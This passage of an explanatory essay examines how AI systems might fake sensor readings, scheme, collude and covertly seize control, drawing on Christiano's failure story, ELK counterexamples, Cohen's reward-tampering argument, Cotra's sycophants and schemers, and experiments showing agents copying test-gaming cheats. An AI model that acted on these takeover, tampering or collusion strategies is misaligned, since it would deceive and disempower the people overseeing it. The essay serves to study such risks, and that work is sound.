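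ARC objects in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* that the human simulator can improve in the same way. It can guess the hidden sensor's readings and then work out what a person who saw both sets of readings would believe. A capable machine may have little trouble learning about the sensor, either by noticing it or by studying what the owner has done before. When in doubt, it can assume the sensor exists.

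Engineers could instead keep the hidden sensor out of training and use it only as an alarm. This is more promising, but the alarm becomes less informative each time they use it. Suppose a training method is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one produces an honest system 90 percent of the time, a crude tamperer 8 percent and a thorough tamperer 2 percent. For a bad one, the figures are 5, 75 and 20 percent. Only crude tamperers set off the alarm. If the first system passes, it is about 81 percent likely to be honest. If three systems in a row set off the alarm and the engineers keep running the same method until one passes, that system is only about 20 percent likely to be honest, because the three alarms are strong evidence that the method is bad. A safety team should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to change its approach rather than try again.

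People could also ask an AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering, but this brings back the watchdog problem. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that the experiment might itself involve tampering and so produce convincing evidence that something is wrong. If an AI can produce such evidence in any vault, the evidence doesn't show whether this vault was tampered with before the experiment.

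A more basic doubt is whether the predictor has the knowledge that people want to extract. *Is ELK enough?* considers a plan that fakes every sensor reading to match what the sensor would have shown if the machine had done nothing. A predictor could get the video right by calculating what happens when the machine does nothing. The diamond is safe in that calculation, so even a perfectly honest translator would report that it is in the vault. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC considered the related possibility that a sophisticated predictor might in some sense not know whether it was predicting real smiling people or tampered sensors. ARC called this an extremely weird situation, but if it can happen, better questioning won't help.

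### How well people and models judge

Researchers can already study some of this. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger and colleagues treated faked measurements as a problem for experiments on existing AI. They thought much of the remaining work needed nothing more advanced, and asked for better benchmarks, better detection techniques and experiments that train an AI to act. Benchmarks are useful for comparing detectors, but they need cases where their makers know whether tampering took place. A good score therefore shows that a detector can find the kinds of tampering the benchmark's makers knew how to recognize.

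*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a judgment that has no such answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

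The experts found this very hard. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of others who had scored the same proposals only 53 percent of the time, which is about chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent when the researcher was strongly confident in the revised scores, but these cases made up fewer than a fifth of the revised comparisons. The researchers being compared had not taken part in the same discussion, so the rise doesn't simply mean that one had persuaded the other.

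Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments that put the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another expert would agree with these judgments 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time at its highest effort and 48 percent at low effort. Almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

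The models may be better than this suggests. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 points either way.

The test also measures agreement with experts, who may share a mistake, and choosing a promising project is not the same as spotting a lie. But it shows how much depends on having something to measure. AI agents at Anthropic had beaten experienced researchers' ideas for reducing misbehavior when a set of benchmarks could score the results. Without such a score, the models did little better than guessing, and the experts agreed reliably only on a small, carefully selected set of cases. People choosing between a frightening story and a reassuring one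 would also have no such score, and the stories would come from AIs trained on what people find convincing.

### A proof that people did not have to follow

Still, people can sometimes trust an answer they don't understand, even if they have no reason to trust the machine that produced it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. There was no paper, as Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading the code at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

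The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they explained that it met four conditions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared.

1. The statement is right. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had carefully checked its wording.
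2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they match.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic system helped check an Anthropic system's proof. Anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks, though it would be worrying if his were the only ones.

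Lean's official checker once had a flaw that made it unreliable, which its developers fixed within four hours of finding it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误*, 2026). The independent programs matter because a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every one of them.

This worked because people had written down an exact statement of what they wanted, and understood it, before they had a proof. They also had a checking program that was tiny compared with the proof and didn't depend on the good faith of the proof's author. The checker received the entire proof, whereas a vault's camera shows only part of what happens in the vault. A machine trained only to make proofs look convincing would gain nothing from that training here.

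A factory has no such statement. Whether a part belongs to a weapon may depend on what a dozen other factories could do with it, and nobody in the April 2021 story understands enough to write a definition that covers every case. If engineers did write one, a computer could check the blueprints against it, but people would still need sensors to check whether the building matched the blueprints. A treaty has the same two problems. Its terms, such as "attack" and "responsible", call for judgment, and whether states comply depends on events across whole continents, which a checker can't simply read from a file.

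Proofs could still block some of the methods the machines use in the story. Engineers can specify exactly what a camera's software must do, and a machine could prove that no outside message can make the software alter a picture. People could then trust the software without understanding the proof. But the proof would not cover a machine changing the chip the software runs on or putting a screen in front of the lens.

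## Why the story ends with the sensors being seized

A machine that can put a screen in front of a lens still needs a reason to do it. By the last stage of the April 2021 story, machines have run the economy for years, and the results are excellent by every measure people have. If the machines are only trying to make the world look good, the obvious plan is to keep running the economy as they have been.

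Christiano explains this ending in various parts of *Another (outer) alignment failure story* and in his replies to readers. A machine that controls what the sensors record can get a higher rating than any real world would. The main remaining threat to this false picture is people, who could still investigate and correct it. But a takeover that people could see would get a terrible rating, so it has to be complete and leave no record.

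### A picture that has to last

Late in the story, the machines have little left to gain. In the invented example of the city, honest work earned a rating of 8 and a staged city earned 10. Suppose honest work now earns 9.9. The extra 0.1 can still be enough reason for the machine to overthrow humanity. It weighs that gain only against the risk of failing, because what people would lose never reaches the record.

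Suppose a failed takeover scores -100 and a successful one scores 10. If the chance of success is p, an attempt scores 10p - 100(1 - p) on average, or 110p - 100. This exceeds 9.9 only if p is above about 99.9 percent. At the earlier rating of 8, the threshold would be about 98.2 percent. The better the machines serve people, the more certain of success they must be before they attempt a takeover. On these numbers, we would expect a long period of good behavior whether or not a takeover was coming.

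People's earlier repairs also affect the ending. A fraud counts against the machine even if people discover it years later, so the machine rarely gains from a temporary deception. But this penalty does not deter a deception that also removes everyone who could discover it, so the only fraud that still benefits the machine may be a total and permanent one.

The seizure also has to happen nearly all at once. If the machines seized 99 cameras out of 100, the last one would film them doing it. People would also have foreseen a partial seizure, because they check forecasts of what their sensors will show and reject any plan that leads to visible trouble. Bystanders could hardly miss the takeover, since the machines smash equipment and kill people, but no evidence of it survives in any record that someone will later judge.

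This argument depends on what "human judgment" means in the machines' goal. If the goal is the approval of living people who are free to investigate, seizing the sensors would defeat it. Christiano's argument requires the goal to concern the verdict entered in the training data, regardless of who or what enters it. The data are consistent with both goals as long as free people supply all the verdicts.

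### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) based a formal argument on the same ambiguity. They considered an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and concluded that such an agent can never tell the message apart from what the message is about.

The example makes the problem easier by assuming away human raters' mistakes. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward, and the agent picks actions to maximize its future rewards.

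At first, two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. One is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

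Michael Cohen went through the six assumptions behind this conclusion in a podcast interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of testing those hypotheses.
3. It does not start out strongly convinced that the reward comes from the box and not the camera.
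4. Testing is cheap compared with the reward at stake.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take over the world, and a sufficiently advanced agent would find it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat weaker opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

The third assumption often fails for narrow systems. For a chess program, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is very simple. The alternative hypothesis involves a planet, a computer and people who read its output, none of which the program needs to model to play well. A system that manages factories needs a model of computers and cameras anyway, so the hypothesis about the camera adds little complexity.

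The last two assumptions explain why tampering with a camera would lead to catastrophe. One of the interviewers suggested that the agent could just change the memory cell that holds its reward, which sounds much easier than conquering the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut the agent down the next day. To keep its reward high, the agent would have to secure the cell against people, and then against rarer dangers such as comets. It would make more effort even if that only raised its chance of a perfect score over the next million years from 99.9999 percent to 99.99999 percent. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter wrote that the agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around its camera.

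This argument is more general than Christiano's in one way, because even a perfect measurement has to reach the machine through something physical, so better judges would not remove the problem. It also applies to the repairs in the April 2021 story. An interviewer asked whether engineers could hold up the piece of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that this reward didn't count. Cohen answered that they would need some signal for "didn't count", such as a button. The agent could then hypothesize that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. A penalty for discovered fraud works like the button. It teaches the machine that its reward is whatever the records show after all corrections, and a machine that prevents corrections does well by that standard.

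Cohen thought the question was still open. Each exception makes the camera hypothesis more complicated, while the hypothesis about the box stays the same. With enough exceptions, an agent that favors simple explanations might ignore the camera, and he wanted people to study whether this could work.

He was more hopeful about breaking the other assumptions. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has no time to make up the reward it loses by experimenting. One that cares about the next hour would struggle to take over the world in time, though it might find a way to stop the clock that measures the hour. Another design locks a human operator in a sealed room with the agent, which cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent might manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason to plan for anything outside the room. A third kind of agent judges every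 plan by the worst outcome it considers reasonably plausible, so it avoids plans unlike anything anyone has tried.

These remedies fit poorly with the story's economy. One person has to understand everything useful that comes out of the sealed room, but people in the story rely on machines because they no longer understand the work. Short horizons are also hard to combine with judgment in hindsight, since a machine that avoids frauds people will discover next year must have goals that extend that far. Christiano assumed that anyone who wanted to stay competitive would need systems that can plan far ahead. If short-sighted systems turn out to be nearly as useful, both arguments are much weaker.

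Cohen also doubted that a weaker agent would show a weaker version of the behavior. An agent that can't take over gets shut down for doing anything that looks bad, so tampering is a poor strategy for it. This makes his argument hard to test safely, because its main prediction is about systems strong enough to take over.

### Three things a system might have learned

The ending with the sensors depends on "correct" generalization, the first of three ways in which Christiano thought trained systems might generalize.

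In the second, a system tries to keep its loss (the error that training is designed to reduce) low. It identifies with some copy of itself that is receiving training data, and it cares only about the data that reach that copy. In the third, the system has some unrelated goal and does well in training so that it can gain power to use later.

| What the system is trying to do | What it has to seize | When failure comes | What would help |
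|---|---|---|---|
| Make things look good to augmented human judgment | All the sensors and records that could carry bad news, at once | Latest | More sensors, better protected, and new ideas about what to watch |
| Get a low loss for its own copy | The computers that run the copy and the data that reach it | Usually somewhat earlier | Changing what the system learns to care about |
| Pursue an unrelated goal | Enough power to keep people from taking back its resources | Usually somewhat earlier | Changing what it learns to care about, or detecting the goal before it has power |

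Christiano wrote that the second and third cases offer more technical "outs", which he did not list, but that building or hardening sensors would help much less. One plausible reason to expect more outs is that the system's goal in these cases differs from what training rewards, so engineers might find a way to train a different goal without first learning to judge outcomes they can't understand.

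Sensors help less. A thousand cameras around a city do little to stop a system from tampering with the computers it runs on. A system with a hidden goal behaves well while people can correct it, so even perfect cameras record nothing wrong during that time. When it acts on that goal, people may see everything it does and still be unable to stop it.

The second case may be closer to the first than the table suggests. A system that openly took over its own data center would not have to deceive the rest of the world, but people could cut its power. To prevent that, it would have to hold the building against everyone who wanted it back, which by Cohen's reasoning could mean disempowering them all.

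The obvious objection to the April 2021 ending, and a strong one, is that something else would go wrong first. Christiano expected some people at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to find this failure "super implausible", since the other two kinds of system can act without corrupting every sensor. He himself thought systems with a different aim would conspire against people much earlier. The ending requires the first kind of generalization to be common enough, for long enough, that the other kinds of system don't take over first.

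He chose this version partly because he was interested in outer alignment and partly because it is simpler. He also thought it was relevant to AI systems with hidden goals, because people will use many AI systems to predict and prevent treachery, and those systems could fail in the way the April 2021 story describes. He told a reader that if people could stay well enough informed to survive the events of the story, they would be informed in roughly the way they need to be to avoid treachery. He allowed for exceptions, such as many systems failing together across a whole civilization.

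The story is worth studying even if its ending is unlikely, because oversight that fails against machines that pursue only good reports will probably also fail against machines with secret plans. But oversight that catches every fake report could still miss a system that files honest ones until it no longer has to.

### The child who inherits a company

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) explained the difference between these aims with a story about hiring. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make. The child gets no résumés or references and must choose using whatever interview or work trial they can invent.

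Many people apply because the child is so rich. Saints want to help the child and protect their long-term interests. Sycophants will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company for their own purposes.

The child could ask candidates to explain their plans, but would choose the plan that sounds best to an eight-year-old. Hiring whoever makes decisions most like the child's would probably ruin the company. The most sensible test, and the closest to how companies train AI, is to let each adult run the company for a while and compare the results. But a sycophant can make the bank balance look good, and a schemer can do an excellent job until the trial is over.

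Cotra applied this to a financial advisor that puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful, much like the advisor in the April 2021 story. She wrote that sycophantic models might also learn to edit the cameras and sensors that people rely on. People would catch and punish some of this tampering. The model might then become a saint or learn to hide its tampering, and she saw no clear way to tell which had happened if it was good enough at hiding.

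Her example of a schemer is a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so training happens to produce a model that wants to understand chemistry and physics. Later the model realizes that it is an AI in training and that people wanted it to care about drugs. If it pursued its curiosity openly, they would retrain it. So it designs the best drugs it can, even when that means giving up chances to learn. Once it judges that nobody can control it, it starts building particle colliders to learn more physics.

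The two bad employees have different reasons to fear the day when the child grows up and goes through the accounts. A sycophant who will lose everything if the adult is unhappy must make sure the adult never finds out. A schemer doesn't care whether the adult finds out, as long as the adult can no longer do anything about it. The machines in the April 2021 story are unusually far-sighted sycophants, because their training makes them answer to the adult as well as the child, so they need the sensors to keep the adult from finding out.

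None of the job candidates exactly matches a system that wants its own copy to get a low loss. The closest match would be an employee who cares only about the grade on his performance review and locks himself in the room where the child writes it.

The analogy leaves out some possibilities. One reader pointed out that a saint with a slightly wrong idea of the child's interests could also do enormous harm. Another noted that engineers are in effect raising the adults they hire, so they might notice early in training that a model is becoming a sycophant or a schemer and change how they train it. Cotra said her view was unstable, but she gave considerable weight to the pessimistic side.

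### Whether trained systems want reward

In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner raised a different objection, arguing that training on reward does not produce systems that want reward at all. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can, each press strengthens the parts of the network that recognize and pick up trash. The robot may eventually learn what the button does, but it has no history of acting for the sake of the button. It might even avoid pressing the button, since that could train away its interest in trash.

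Turner also compared training with evolution, which selected people for having surviving offspring. Most people don't have that as their goal, and many use contraception. So a process can select for something without its products pursuing it.

Hear This Idea's interviewers put a version of this to Cohen, who suggested doing without the word "reward". He described an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to work out what counts as success in each one, and it can only do this from something it observes, such as the score. An agent can interfere with any observation it treats as evidence about its goal. Cohen also found it hard to believe that a system could, without trying to, get far more reward than any person could.

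He answered that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually live. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. But a training program that includes a model of the world can test a behavior in imagined situations, including ones that have never occurred, and drop it if it would earn less reward there.

Turner and Cohen disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Turner's argument fits a system that learns a fixed set of habits, while Cohen's fits one that must keep discovering what its task is. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer gwern had argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of training methods. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad that range is.

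Turner seems right that wanting reward doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. But he has since given up one of his reasons for thinking it unlikely, which was that a system would form its main goals before it had a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he used to, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

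If Turner is right, trained systems may leave the sensors alone but could still harm people. A system that has learned to pursue something other than reward could aim for clean streets or for particle colliders. His objection therefore counts heavily against the ending of the April 2021 story, but less so against the broader worry that trained systems will have dangerous aims.

The early experiments support him on direct tampering. In 2024 Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, to see whether it would then rewrite its own reward function. It almost never did, although the function was plainly broken. The model was much weaker than the systems of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do.

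There is much more evidence of reward hacking, in which a system gets a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites Denison's work and a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as showing that reward hacking can spread to unrelated tasks. Still, as Turner points out, a model that writes code to fool a test may only be looking for a way to pass. It need not care about the score itself, let alone plan to protect it from people. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluator METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved in that attack were mainly trying to understand how their test's scorer worked.

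### Whether the machines have to conspire

Christiano did not think the ending of the April 2021 story needed a plot among all the machines, which would seem far-fetched because thousands of companies and governments own them. He thought many of the machines would gain from the same deception even though they were rivals. He added that his assumption of "correct" generalization makes this easier, because it leaves more room for outcomes that suit every AI. For example, two advertising systems can both have records that show a perfect campaign, even though they can't both win the same customer.

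Cohen reached a similar view. He imagined a very advanced agent telling the others that it is about to take over and will make sure they all get the highest possible reward forever if they just keep quiet. He saw no reason for them to refuse. Even two equally powerful agents could share the work of defending both their reward signals, since a system that deflects comets protects both.

An interviewer asked about giving one agent the goal of stopping the other. Cohen compared this to two people throwing basketballs at a hoop from opposite sides and hoping the balls collide every time. The balance ends when either person makes a mistake.

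He passes too quickly over trust. Once the advanced agent has won, it no longer needs the others, and they have no way to make it keep its promise. A weaker agent might prefer a guaranteed reward now for exposing the plan. Cotra describes optimists who hope to use this by rewarding sycophants for pointing out what other models are doing wrong. Her pessimists expect most models to be schemers, which don't care about human approval and would gain more by cooperating with one another than by helping people.

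As with the hundred cameras, the chance of exposure depends heavily on whether the machines act independently. Suppose a thousand machines know about the plan, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a way people can understand. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. If they are copies of one model that all reach the same decision, the chance is 99 percent. An economy that runs on a few models is therefore much more exposed to a silent takeover than one that runs on many different models, even if the machines never communicate.

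Vaid tested how easily bad behavior spreads among current agents. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Vaid told the agents not to special-case the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

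In the team experiments, agents could read a file containing their teammates' earlier code. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. These figures come from separate experiments with the same model.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled as accepted | 94% |
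| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Agents cheated about as often whether or not a cheating teammate recommended its method in the team chat (53 of 84 when it did, 54 of 84 when it said nothing). The label had a much larger effect. Even agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

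Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. Alternatively, agents may simply learn from the file that a method works, which would explain why some copied cheats they knew a reviewer had rejected. Either way, many agents can do the same forbidden thing because they respond to the same signal, which is roughly how Christiano imagines his machines.

The experiments were very different from a sensor takeover. The agents wrote small programs, anyone who read the code could see the cheats, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbors, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing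 an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record.

Models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If even a few inspectors in the April 2021 story did the same, and people could understand their reports, the plan would probably fail.

Honest agents had less success with other agents, and their success depended heavily on when they spoke. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

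## How long it takes and why no one stops it

As with Vaid's honest agents, a warning in the April 2021 story helps only if it comes early enough for people to act on it. In his notes to *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano allowed about three years between a "kind of weird" world and the singularity, the point where technology changes far too fast for people to keep up. That felt a bit fast to him, and his own guess was 3 to 30 years, depending largely on what counts as "kind of weird".

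How long the failure takes depends partly on what is technically possible and partly on what governments allow. Competition between the United States and China could push both countries to adopt AI very quickly, and the same pressure that shortens the time people have also keeps them from stopping the machines. Regulators could slow adoption by refusing to let companies build huge factories that people only pretend to understand.

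### Where the three years come from

In his December 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano explained why he expected a short transition. The cost of getting the same work out of an AI system halves in roughly a year. This matters little while AI does little of the world's work. Even a company with self-driving cars gains little from cheaper neural networks, because running them is a small part of its costs. But once AI systems can replace workers and researchers, halving their cost is more like doubling the workforce.

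As an invented example, suppose human and AI output are equal in year 0, and then human output grows 3 percent a year while AI output doubles every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| -6 | 84 | 1.6 | 2% |
| -3 | 92 | 12.5 | 12% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 109 | 800 | 88% |

In a model that treats people and AI as interchangeable, AI still looks like a modest industry three years before it matches human output, and within three years of matching it, people contribute only about an eighth of the total. Christiano called such a model very unrealistic, and bottlenecks would slow growth in the later years, but he thought the basic shape of the curve was fairly robust.

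Other researchers expected a much faster change. Christiano thought Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI would see a good chance that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labor obsolete in only about a month. In that picture, AI systems in a laboratory improve one another through many generations before they do much outside it. Christiano objected that when AI systems first match human AI researchers, they only double the research effort. If AI's productivity had been doubling every year, the next doubling would still take about six months. AI would also be good at many other jobs by then, so the world would already have seen a year or more of impressive uses.

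### What more time would buy

Christiano thought a much faster takeoff would make the story much scarier and a much slower one would make it significantly less scary, mainly because people would have more time to solve the problems. If a fraud takes a year to come to light, people can learn from about three such discoveries in three years, or thirty in thirty years. If the whole story lasts three months, the machines take over before the investor tries to withdraw the money and discovers the fraud.

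People may be able to do more than the calendar time suggests, because AI could fit many years' worth of alignment research into a few. Christiano meant this when he expected people to have more time than they do in the story. That would require AI to speed up alignment research about as much as it speeds up everything else, and so far AI researchers have done best on problems where people can already measure success.

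He also thought that alignment work done well in advance might be especially valuable only if takeoff is much faster than in the story, or if people respond much worse. Otherwise, people living through the transition would presumably do most of the useful work, with better tools and real systems to study.

### Reasons to keep going

Unlike a story in which a machine takes over in a weekend, a story that unfolds over three years has to explain why people don't stop it. Many of them see the danger and carry on anyway, even though for part of that time they could still scrap the factories.

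Christiano's first explanation is military rivalry, which can prevent a halt even when both sides are frightened. As an invented example, suppose two countries each score 10 if both race to build AI and nothing goes wrong, 5 if both halt, and -100 if there is a catastrophe. A country that halts alone scores -20 if its rival builds AI without a catastrophe. Let p be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, whether one country races or both do.

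| What happens | Average score for a country |
|---|---|
| Both race | 10(1 - p) - 100p |
| It halts alone | -20(1 - p) - 100p |
| Both halt | 5 |

Unless catastrophe is certain, a country does better by racing than by halting alone. Yet both countries do better by halting together once the risk of catastrophe, p, exceeds about 4.5 percent. Even if both believed the risk was 40 percent, neither would have a reason to halt first.

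This result depends on the assumption that one country's halt doesn't reduce the danger. If a halt by the leading country halved the chance of catastrophe, perhaps because its rival had been copying its work, halting alone would be the better choice once p exceeded about 43 percent. That threshold is still much higher than the one for a joint halt.

The second reason is the forecasts that a country's own AI systems can make in the story, showing what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. These forecasts may well be accurate, but they predict only what people will observe. They would show military decline but not a successful seizure of the sensors, which would leave no trace in any record. So when leaders compare the forecasts for stopping and continuing, stopping looks clearly harmful and continuing looks harmless, even if no AI system has falsified either forecast.

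The benefits of AI are also visible, and critics have little to offer in response. Christiano told Filan that declining to use some kinds of AI could be quite expensive. In the story, judging AI systems over a longer period has fixed every failure so far, and any remaining danger would involve a longer delay or a more elaborate deception than anyone has seen. Many people would worry vaguely that all the systems might fail together. But if the only advice was to be scared and do less, Christiano expected developers to answer that someone else would do the same thing even worse.

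The last reason is dependence. People have no good way to take work back from AI if nobody else can do it nearly as well. In his 2023 talk, Christiano pointed out that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may take over this job too. After that, even the companies that introduced the AI systems might not know how to manage without them.

The machines may also be able to prevent a reversal. Christiano asked Filan to imagine 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. He compared the systems to bad employees, who might not only embezzle a little money but also take away people's ability to replace them. If people then decided that things were going badly, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the machines, would want to keep the changes. Unless people were very careful, AI would also run most of the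 militaries that mattered.

This comparison explains the end of the April 2021 story better than the middle. The machines in the story pursue good ratings, and one that refused a shutdown order on camera would get a terrible rating. As long as people control the records, most machines should obey, and the main obstacles to shutting them down are the lack of a substitute and the fear of China. The machines' resistance becomes decisive only when they can resist without leaving a record.

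Christiano did not expect many people to resist openly. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions never lead to anything. This person can't find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable. He thought that if people did push back hard, the result could look more like a violent conflict.

### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has argued that people would not let a slow AI catastrophe run its course. He says people usually stop uses of technology that are bad for humanity, though he admits that this is not very reliable, since plenty of harmful uses continue. But a slow AI catastrophe would be more harmful than anything before it, so he expects unprecedented support for preventing it, other things being equal.

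Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent. No country has used one in war since 1945, although some might have gained a temporary advantage by doing so. But people had seen what the weapons did to two cities, and leaders knew that retaliation would follow almost at once and that a nuclear war would be ruinous. People in the April 2021 story have no comparable knowledge of a sensor takeover. The early frauds look like ordinary crime, the takeover comes years later, and nobody can show in advance that continuing will end badly.

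The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on AI systems that seek power, preferred a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. Emitters bear only part of the harm they cause, and the same might be true of a company or country that takes risks with AI for profit or power.

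Carlsmith noted that harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace than harm from emissions. He also found it plausible that AI failures would grow more severe but that people would contain and correct them.

Ngo's argument works well for harm that people can see. In the story, they respond quickly and successfully when drones become dangerous. The argument works much less well for a danger that stays invisible until it is too late to reverse. Even climate change is an optimistic comparison, because emitters do not control the world's thermometers. Consensus on climate change also took the better part of a century after the first calculation, and people in the story have three years. But a company that loses control of its AI could be among the first victims, which gives it a stronger reason for restraint than most emitters have.

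### Wars and reckless owners

Kokotajlo, who organized the vignettes workshop, doubted that the world would stay at peace for so long. Rapid technological change gives some countries an advantage, or makes them think they have one, and they may risk war because of it. He suspected that seventy years without a major war owed a lot to luck. Nuclear deterrence might also weaken if a country learned to shoot down missiles or prevent their launch.

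Christiano accepted that luck might have played a part. But he was extremely skeptical of another explanation Kokotajlo had raised, that the record looks peaceful only because people killed in a major war would not be around to examine it. He added that the takeoff in his story might feel shorter than those seventy years to the people in it.

Kokotajlo's objection is strong if technological change makes war likely, but fairly weak if only the passing of time matters. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough sense of the difference. It estimates the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet, starting from the assumption that every possible yearly rate is equally likely. After seventy years without a major war, it gives a 4 percent chance of one in the next three years and a 30 percent chance in the next thirty. But if the danger depends on how much the world changes, and the next three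 years bring as much change as the previous seventy, the chance of a major war in those three years is about 50 percent.

Kokotajlo also expected some groups to build AI systems that didn't try to make things look good to people. He mentioned scientists who thought it would be enough to make an AI curious, and others who thought it was right for machines to replace humanity. Some developers might just threaten to unplug a system that misbehaved.

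Christiano replied that such systems do exist in his story. They add to the competitive pressure but account for a minority of it, because the failure comes before careful owners have fallen far behind by paying for sensors and occasional expensive audits. If reckless owners start with 1 percent of the world's machines and gain 5 percent a year relative to everyone else, they will have only about 1.2 percent after three years and 4.2 percent after thirty. His reply is convincing as long as oversight stays this cheap and the reckless owners' small share of machines can't do great damage.

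Kokotajlo thought the least plausible part of the story was how competent society is, and Christiano had similar doubts. A less competent society would find it harder to negotiate a halt. It would also have more visible accidents, which might persuade more people that a halt was needed.

### A negotiated halt

One reader suggested that people should at least try to negotiate while they can still shut the factories down. AI negotiators could help broker an international agreement to stop development until people understood the technology better, and AI-designed systems could help enforce it. Christiano said this might be the easiest way to avoid the failure in the story, though it was not the solution he was most focused on. He also considered it an important way for advance preparation to pay off.

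A halt would be easier to check than the behavior of running machines. An idle factory ships nothing and an idle data center uses little power, and inspectors can confirm both without understanding the machines inside. Relying on AI-designed surveillance is riskier, because the evidence that the machines had stopped would then come partly from the machines themselves. Countries would do better to reach an agreement while human inspectors can still do some of the checks.

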